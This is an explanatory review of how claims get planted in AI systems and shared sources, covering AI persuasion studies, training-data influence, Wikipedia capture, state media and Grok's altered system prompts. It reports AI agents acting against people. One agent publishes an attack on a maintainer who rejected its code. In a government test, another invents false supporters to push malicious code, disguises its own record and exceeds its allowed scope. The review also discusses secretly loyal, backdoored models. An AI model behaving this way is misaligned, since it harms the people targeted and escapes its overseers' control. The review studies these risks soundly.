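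The researchers then set up a chain of six agents, all running on Qwen2.5-7B. They instructed the first agent to love one of these numbers, and it had to spread this love to the next agent, which wrote to the one after it. Unlike the self-copying messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred, these messages never named the animal they were promoting. The researchers discarded the few conversations in which its name came up.

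Agents all along the chain named lions more often than an agent that had had no conversation. On average over the ten numbers, the first agent did so 427 times as often and the last 3.1 times as often. But talking about any number raised the rate. Compared with conversations about random numbers, the increase was about 20-fold for the first agent and twofold for the last. By the end of the chain, the difference from conversations about random numbers was still statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

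The large multiples also start from a very low rate. With the most effective number, the first agent's rate rose 1,386-fold. No rate can exceed 100%, so the original rate must have been below 0.08%. The last agent's rate rose 9.4-fold, which means it named a lion in fewer than 1% of its answers.

The effect on truthfulness was also small. The researchers picked numbers that made the model more or less accurate on a test of common misconceptions, then ran a chain of three agents. The third agent scored 73.8% on average after conversations about the harmful numbers and 74.2% after conversations about the helpful ones. The model scored 78.7% with no conversation, so having a conversation lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 4.9 points, while the choice of number changed it by only 0.4 points.

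An attacker who wants to spread a specific claim, such as that pelorvane is safe with wine, would do far better to state it directly. The link between a number and an animal also differs from model to model, so a chain of different models should weaken the bias further. Anyone who reads the messages can also see the agents' enthusiasm for a three-digit number, even though the lion stays hidden.

### Training on stories about AI

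Text can also change a later model's behaviour by describing how AI systems behave. The web has many novels, news stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or resist being switched off. Some researchers worry that a model trained on enough of them will learn to act that way when told it is an AI.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus roughly 1% synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems choosing harmful actions, and the other's showed them choosing acceptable ones.

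The models then answered 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which served the AI's own interests at people's expense, for instance by avoiding a shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not in the other 1,503.

| Training text | Harmful choice, situations in the documents | Harmful choice, other situations |
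|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations that the documents didn't describe. The harmful examples added only six points, and nothing in other situations, possibly because ordinary web text already contains plenty of examples of AI misbehaving and the model learns little from more of them.

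The researchers then tuned all four models into chatbots in the same way. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on harmful examples throughout pretraining also behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because tuning can more easily correct a behaviour that the model has already learned to recognise. But when the researchers added harmful examples only late in training, the damage lasted through tuning.

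The models were small and answered questions with two possible answers, and each version was trained only once. Choosing an answer about a shutdown is also very different from resisting a shutdown. The tuning was simpler than that used by leading companies, and the text might have less influence on a model after more thorough tuning.

Most outsiders could not add enough text to do this. One percent of the pretraining corpus was 5 billion tokens, or about 100 million comments of the length that Graf and colleagues tested. Adding examples at the end of training required a tenth as much text, but developers choose the text for that stage more carefully. A model that writes a developer's synthetic data would have much better access to the training data than any outsider.

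### An AI system that writes for its successors

AI systems also wrote the documents in this experiment. Tice and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, produce nearly 15 million. The experiment shows that AI-written text can shape a later model's conduct. It is not evidence that any of the models intended this, because they wrote what the researchers asked for.

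One of the test questions describes that motive. An AI designing its successor's training can either pass on the goals its developers specified or secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. The tested model only had to pick an answer and did not train a successor.

None of these studies documents an AI system writing to influence its successors outside a test. They are experiments, not searches for real cases, so they can't rule out that it has happened.

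It would be hard to recognise a real case of a model deliberately shaping its successor. Subliminal learning passes on a teacher model's preferences whether or not the teacher is trying to, so a bias in the successor would not prove that its predecessor intended it. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) warns that it may be impossible to trace such a failure to a single model. Investigators would need evidence of intent, such as notes or reasoning about the successor that the model produced while writing the training data.

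## Persuading the people who write, check and repeat claims

Most of the routes described so far involve people. Volunteers accept or reverse edits to Wikipedia, programmers decide which changes go into public software, and patients and reporters repeat what an AI assistant told them. Someone who wants to plant a claim can try to persuade these people, much as they might use a self-copying message to persuade AI agents.

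Suppose a Wikipedia editor is about to delete the sentence saying that pelorvane is safe with wine. An AI system could argue with her on the article's discussion page until she changes her mind, or it could have ten accounts ask to keep the sentence, so that she thinks she is outnumbered. Creating a false majority doesn't require a good argument, and it also influences people who read the discussion without joining in, whereas arguing reaches one person at a time. Researchers have run large experiments on how well AI systems argue, but they know much less about false majorities.

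### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated how much they agreed with a statement before and after chatting with a model instructed to change their view. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive chat.

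On average, the model moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Chats were more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The table shows how much other changes added.

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (open models) | 2.3 |
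| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3, possibly by chance |

The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. An attacker could therefore build a persuasive chatbot from a small, freely available model, without having to get around a large company's safeguards.

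Tailoring messages to each reader made little difference here, though many people worry that AI systems will tailor propaganda this way. Of the eight instructions tested, telling the model to give facts worked best. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

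These extra claims were often false. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The newer GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate 62% of the time when the researchers told it to give facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer GPT-4o was also 12.5 points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version.

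When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive, so lies don't necessarily persuade better than the truth. False claims seem to be a by-product of asking a model for as many facts as possible. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be false.

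### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

Those experiments had no human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that included them, with 6,923 participants. Participants held text chats with either a person or an AI system and weren't told which. In three of the experiments, the chats were about UK policy. The control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

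The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The tournament winners in the table below were selected through a contest among 1,154 members of the public. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, were each paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers raise money for a living, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations.

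| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who had opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

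The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their one-point improvement could be due to chance.

Making the AI's replies shorter and slower had a much larger effect. The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage therefore seems to come more from the quantity of material than from skill in arguing. The rules may have exaggerated that advantage a little, because the human persuaders couldn't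 paste in prepared text.

Listeners were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to people who check claims, because the participants were ordinary survey-takers discussing policy with a stranger. A Wikipedia editor can ask for a source and take a week to read it, so replying quickly gives the AI little advantage. But a reply with 37 claims takes a lot of checking, and a tired volunteer may give in or stop replying.

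In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, and the AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI persuasion can affect actions as well as stated opinions, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is an easy decision.

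### How long persuasion lasts

Most of the effect fades within months. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

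This fading is a serious problem for a political campaign, which needs voters to stay persuaded until election day. It protects reference works and software much less. An editor who is persuaded for only one afternoon can restore the sentence about pelorvane, and it stays until somebody else removes it. An attacker might keep someone persuaded by repeating the conversation, but the researchers have not yet tested this.

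### Crowds of invented people

Readers often take agreement as evidence, and they are right to do so when the people who agree have made up their minds separately. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that pelorvane is safe or unsafe with wine, and that anyone who looks into the question gets it right 70% of the time. If five people look into it independently and all conclude that it is safe, the odds that it is safe become

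(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

If one person looked into it and posted the conclusion from five accounts, the odds that it is right should be only 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. If that person is lying, the posts provide no evidence. A false majority works by making one source look like many, since the reader sees the same five posts in every case.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI could produce such majorities cheaply. It defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work on several platforms. Older networks of false accounts could often be spotted because they posted the same text at the same time. Agents that each have their own style, timing and history would be harder to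 link to one another.

Schroeder and colleagues cite evidence for several parts of this threat: laboratory studies in which language models changed people's beliefs, and fabricated media in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also cite the Pravda network as a sign that propagandists already write for AI training data, though its effect on trained models remains unproven.

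The researchers suggest that complete swarms could run millions of small experiments on readers, slowly change a community's language, harass critics out of public life, and weaken trust in courts and election officials until people accept emergency rule. They call these possibilities conditional, and their paper reports no experiment with a working swarm.

Their main historical example also gives some reason for doubt. In 2016, a Russian organisation used false accounts run by people to try to influence American voters on Twitter. 1% of users saw 70% of its material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held such operations back. But that operation also had trouble reaching anyone outside a small group. Cheaper, faster writing does not by itself solve this, because a swarm would still have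 to get its accounts into communities that don't already agree with it.

### An attack on a maintainer's reputation

Anyone can read the code of open-source software and propose changes to it, but a small number of maintainers, many of them volunteers, approve or reject each proposal. Unlike most edits to Wikipedia, a proposed change has no effect until a maintainer accepts it, so an attacker has a strong reason to put pressure on the maintainer.

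In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on the OpenClaw software, proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then looked into his background and published an attack on his character, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the post accused him of "gatekeeping" and said he had rejected the code because he didn't want contributions from AI agents.

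Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, calls this an attempt to shame him into accepting the change. He used public records to reconstruct the agent's activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. He considers this good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The pattern makes it unlikely that a person was typing everything, but it doesn't show who chose to attack him. As Shambaugh acknowledges, someone could have told the agent beforehand to hit back at anyone who got in its way.

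The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator apologised and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication, but would have a motive to say this even if it were false. 404 Media also warns that people have exaggerated what such agents do, and that much of the activity on Moltbook, the social network for agents, came from humans.

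Shambaugh already knew that his attacker was an agent, and he spent hours that day writing a public reply, which he thinks has protected his reputation so far. He expects later targets to be less prepared. He argues that reputation normally keeps people honest, because someone who publishes a false accusation can lose other people's trust. An agent with an invented name has little to lose, and its owner can copy or replace it.

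A senior reporter at Ars Technica then used AI while writing about the attack, and the resulting article attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and the reporter apologised. Nobody had set out to persuade the reporter. The false quotations were published because the reporter trusted the tool and didn't check them with Shambaugh.

### Invented supporters in a government test

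In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive a maintainer by inventing several people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to find out the most the models could do.

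One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

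AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

These figures don't give a reliable rate for other settings. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it could only solve the challenge by going beyond its intended scope, which probably encouraged it to break rules. But agents also broke rules in some runs with correct instructions.

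AISI had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor forbidden it. It can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Even so, this is evidence that an AI system can choose to invent supporters to complete a task, and it is much better evidence than a forecast. It is still a very small example compared with a swarm of thousands.

The invented supporters failed because the maintainer judged the code itself. Zhemao's did better on Chinese Wikipedia, where editors weren't checking her claims against her sources. False majorities should work better where people count supporters or rely on a contributor's reputation than where someone examines the work. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

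### Scarce attention and trust

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI misinformation are exaggerated. They say false stories are already cheap to make and easy to find, yet most internet users see very few of them. A small, active group consumes most of them, largely because its members distrust institutions or have strong political loyalties. They therefore expect additional false stories to go mostly unread, because people have limited attention and don't seem to want more misinformation than they can already find.

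The same argument applies to quality. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, so they won't see an improved false story. AI can also improve honest reporting. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that because reliable news is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to give misinformation the advantage. Most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies, and they accept that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

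Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, repeat the argument after the 2024 elections, in which they think AI mattered far less than politicians' willingness to mislead. They also review research on how hard it is to persuade voters. Spending on the 2024 US elections exceeded $15 billion, yet an earlier analysis of 40 field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on choices in general elections at zero. Another experiment removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on whether they voted or how much they liked the candidates.

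The 12.9-point shift in the newer experiments is very large compared with the effects of advertising, so people are easier to persuade than the campaign studies suggest, at least for a while. Other results support the sceptics, since tailoring messages with personal details added less than half a point and the effects faded rapidly.

The experiments don't show that an AI persuader could find an audience. The researchers paid people to take part, and the policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Outside a study, the average change in a population's opinion is roughly

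average change = share of people reached × effect on each person

If one voter in a hundred had such a conversation, average opinion would move by about 0.13 points immediately and 0.02 months later. Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree that reach limits the effect, and note that differences in how many people see a message tend to matter more than differences in how persuasive it is.

But this calculation is about mass opinion, and a planted claim may only have to convince one person. A maintainer who approves a change affects everyone who installs the software, and an editor who keeps a sentence affects everyone who reads the article. These people are easy to reach because they routinely read proposals from strangers. The main obstacle is gaining their trust, and Shambaugh and the maintainer in the AISI case both refused. Two known refusals don't show how often such pressure works, because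 a successful deception may never be discovered.

The situation has also changed since 2023, when Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as speculative the idea that chatbots would pose as humans, build relationships with people and then feed them misinformation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. Those reports are evidence that the tactic is being tried, but they don't show that it changes many minds.

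Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, including about politics, which is a bigger problem for the argument from scarce attention. Propagandists usually have to compete for an audience, but chatbot users ask questions themselves and read the replies. Most of these chatbots aren't instructed to persuade anyone, so the experimental effects don't apply directly. But anyone who could change what a popular chatbot argues for would already have an audience.

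## Who controls the sources that everyone consults

Whoever runs a source decides what goes into it, so they can plant a claim without having to get it past an editor, a filter or a sceptical maintainer, as an outsider must. They may write the reference work that people and AI systems consult, choose the text a model learns from, or set the hidden instructions an assistant follows.

### Croatian Wikipedia

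The editors of each language edition of Wikipedia make most of its rules and choose its administrators, who can block other editors. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators used these powers to control the Croatian edition. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how the group introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and blocked or banned editors who objected or reversed their edits.

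One example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave the low death tolls claimed by known deniers the same weight as professional historians' estimates.

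Unlike Zhemao, who had to hide her inventions from other editors of Chinese Wikipedia, the Croatian group slanted its content openly. Editors had complained about the slant since around 2007, according to *Croatian Wikipedia*, an article by Smallbones (2021) in Wikipedia's volunteer newsletter. The complaints achieved little for years because the people responsible for enforcing the rules were breaking them. The group's leader, known as Kubura, also used a large number of false accounts.

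Volunteers from the wider Wikipedia community banned Kubura from every edition in November 2020. Three months later, an outside expert hired by the Wikimedia Foundation began investigating. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the resulting report, which said the group appeared to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". The report also warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. The foundation told Smallbones that it had not adequately understood some of the risks.

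The investigator partly blamed the way Wikipedia had split closely related languages into separate Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions. This let editors sort themselves by political viewpoint, so each edition had fewer people who disagreed with the majority. But Serbian Wikipedia came out of the same split and seems to have largely avoided capture. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed members of the Croatian and Serbian communities to find out why.

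The researchers concluded that three conditions together made the takeover possible. Croatian Wikipedia looked valuable to capture, its early leaders were slow to share authority with newcomers, and it relied more on personal ties than on formal rules. These conclusions come from interviews and one main comparison, so they can't establish how much each condition mattered. Since 2016 the edition has averaged only 181 active editors a month, while its readers have used about 4 million devices.

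### Grokipedia

A company that owns an encyclopedia can control its content without taking over a community of editors. On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, whose articles come from Grok, the AI model of his company xAI. He had called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda". Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles within days and compared them with Wikipedia's.

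Grokipedia started with only about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but Wikipedia's pages on the same subjects received around 69% of that site's views in October 2025. Just over half of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these included a public log of Grok's changes. The other articles had no log, though some also copied Wikipedia word for word. Grok had mostly rewritten Wikipedia's best articles, especially biographies and articles on politics, society and history.

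Triedman and Mantzarlis rated the sources with a list that Wikipedia's editors keep of websites they often discuss.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sites | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles that cite a blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Same, for articles without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

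The last two rows overstate the difference a little, because Grokipedia's articles are much longer and have about twice as many citations. The ratings also favour Wikipedia, since its own editors made them. Triedman works part-time for a branch of the organisation that runs Wikipedia. But ratings from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result, with 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's going to higher-quality sites. The worst sources are rare in both encyclopedias. For example, 42 of Grokipedia's tens of millions of citations are to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront.

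Two studies appear to disagree about whether Grokipedia cites academic sources more than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited, compared with two for Wikipedia. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared the two encyclopedias' versions of 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-revised articles, and later of 200 more on core topics. It found that Grokipedia gave a smaller share of its citations to academic and news sources. A list of the most-cited sites can miss academic citations spread over many smaller sites, which may explain the difference. The studies also covered different articles, and the second result is more relevant to heavily disputed subjects, where a slant would matter most.

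Poor sources alone don't show that anyone slanted the articles on purpose. Journalists who checked individual entries reported a slant towards Musk's political views, but they may have picked entries where they expected one. Triedman and Mantzarlis also found that articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed more from Wikipedia's than other articles did. That could reflect a deliberate slant, or the model may simply have rewritten those articles more heavily.

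The Croatian administrators had to police their edition for years, one edit at a time. xAI could presumably revise hundreds of thousands of articles by giving Grok new instructions and running it again. Crawlers and search tools can also read Grokipedia, so another company's chatbot could retrieve an article from it and pass xAI's editorial choices on to users.

### State media in training data

A government can influence an AI assistant it doesn't own by controlling what its country publishes. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence in China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department writes scripts that newspapers print as news.

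The researchers collected 530,694 of these scripted articles and 198,872 items from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that carries approved political content. They then searched for matching five-word sequences in almost 190 million Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, a public training corpus. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, overlapped substantially with the state material. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia, which mainland China blocks. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached nearly 24%.

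Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the scripted text from pages that had copied it.

Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs that commercial models had learned this material. They gave each model the first ten words of a typical 20-word state phrase and asked it to continue. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced a close match for about 3% to 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

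Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news about similar topics from the same state-controlled press, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then tuned each version on the same English instructions and asked it, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. They used a separate model to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer.

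All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages answered yes, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

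The scripting therefore has an effect beyond that of the general tone of Chinese writing. But the test probably overstates the effect on a commercial model, because Llama was trained on the articles at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence, and its training data included little other Chinese text to offset them.

### The same question in two languages

A model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, so state media should affect those answers most. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English. They translated each answer into the other language so that nine human judges could compare the pairs without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. The judges picked the Chinese answer as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked it 52.8% of the time, close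 to chance.

A similar test, in which a model judged the answers, found a larger gap in larger models. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The pattern also appeared in answers to questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

These models are now old, but Waight and colleagues say they replicated the memorisation and language results on the newest models available when the paper appeared. For comparison, they tested DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company built under Chinese regulation. It was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, in both languages. This suggests direct control over a model has a more consistent effect than control over part of its training text, though the 99% figure doesn't measure the size of the difference in tone.

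The researchers repeated the language test for 37 countries, using only languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country. The less free a country's press was, the more answers in its language tended to favour its government. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in those languages, so the answers weren't simply more positive about governments in general. This is still a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways. The Llama experiment is the best evidence of a cause, but it covers only China.

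Waight and colleagues think governments' influence on AI so far has been indirect and unintentional, but they worry that governments will now pursue it on purpose. Unlike the Pravda network, a state can censor domestic pages that contradict its claims, as well as publish more pages of its own. State outlets also often leave their articles free to read, while many independent publishers charge readers or try to keep AI companies out.

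Smaller languages are more exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents 118 million state media articles, reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur.

The same mechanism can spread good information. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies also influence what models say. If a health ministry publishes the pelorvane warning in a language that few others write in, the ministry could largely determine the answer patients get in that language.

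### Grok's hidden instructions

A developer can edit an assistant's system prompt, which users normally can't see, to change its answers without retraining it. The new instructions can apply to every user at once, and the developer can remove them just as quickly.

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok's replies brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed because the subject appeared in answers to unrelated questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt early that morning. IT-Online quotes xAI's statement that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy.

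*xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* points out that the company did not reveal who had changed Grok's prompt or exactly what the change said. Grok generated a version of the instruction, but chatbots often invent such details. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever edited the prompt had got around xAI's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

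xAI promised to add checks, monitor Grok's answers around the clock and publish its system prompts on GitHub. This did not prevent another failure. In July it had to undo changes to the prompts because Grok was giving racist answers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Publishing a prompt lets outsiders criticise it, but the company can still put a bad one into service first.

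In both cases the answers were so strange or offensive that users could see something was wrong. A subtler instruction might make an assistant leave the alcohol warning out of its answers about pelorvane and change nothing else. Each omission would look ordinary. Outsiders could find the instruction in a published prompt if that prompt was the one in use. If the developer had instead trained the model to leave out the warning, the prompt would contain no sign of it.

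### Undisclosed loyalties

Some researchers worry that an AI developer, or an insider at one, could train a model to secretly serve someone's interests. This is a hypothetical risk, not an observed case. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the ICML conference, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. The actor might be a hostile state or an executive at the AI company.

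An insider might be able to add a backdoor to a model at the last stage of training, and ordinary tests can miss it. If companies and government offices then rely on that model, one hidden change could affect all of them. For example, the model might put subtle flaws in software only when it is working for a government.

According to the ICML paper, people can already train simple versions of such loyalties into open models, and tests that examine only a model's answers can miss them. The paper also mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model did defer to one person, but this behavior alone doesn't show that anyone built it in or meant to hide it.

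*Secretly Loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a narrower definition, which excludes accidental bias, open loyalty and models that only drop their safeguards when given a password. It argues that an attacker would have gained nothing valuable by corrupting Claude 4 Opus, a model from 2025, because the model wasn't intelligent enough. Developers have since released more capable models, so this argument is less reassuring now. An attacker would still need to keep colleagues from noticing during training and prevent the model from revealing its loyalty in millions of conversations. It is unclear how hard that would be.

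### Ten sources or one source ten times

A slanted source does more harm when other sources depend on it. Suppose that a question about pelorvane has one right and one wrong answer, and that any source has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. A patient consults ten sources. If they all did their own research, the chance that at least six are wrong is

P(6 or more wrong) = Σₖ₌₆¹⁰ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.015%

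where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k sources out of ten. If nine of them copied the tenth, they are all right or all wrong together.

| | Ten independent sources | Ten sources that share one origin |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong answers | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least six are wrong | 0.015% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | one in ten billion | 10% |
| Chance that they disagree | 65% | 0% |

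Anyone who tested the sources one at a time would rate both groups 90% accurate. The difference appears only when the patient compares the sources within a group. Independent sources usually disagree when one of them is wrong, which gives her a reason to look further, but copies never disagree because they all repeat the same mistakes.

Most real sources fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two sources, then averaging n of them is only as reliable as averaging this many independent ones:

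n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth about 1.8 independent ones. Even at 0.2 they are worth only about 3.6.

Different companies' assistants probably tend to make the same errors, because many of them learned from the same web archives and Wikipedia articles, and their searches can return the same pages. In a small example of shared sourcing, Grokipedia's article on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's opening sentences without credit, including the typo "Commissioned on 1996". A reader who checked one article against the other would have found the same claims in those sentences, but this would not have been independent confirmation.

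Other services also use Wikipedia to check claims. Kharazian and colleagues note, for instance, that YouTube attaches Wikipedia's "Flat Earth" article to videos arguing that the earth is flat. An error in such an article would therefore affect both the claim and the information used to check it.

### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

People can correct Wikipedia only if they visit it, and human visits are falling. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views were down roughly 8% from the year before, according to Pew Research Center. Crawlers and other automated visitors viewed pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, equal to nearly half of Wikipedia's average yearly human views over the past decade.

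The Signpost (2026) cites an estimate by the web traffic company Similarweb that monthly visits fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025. The two figures cover different periods and measure different things, so they don't conflict.

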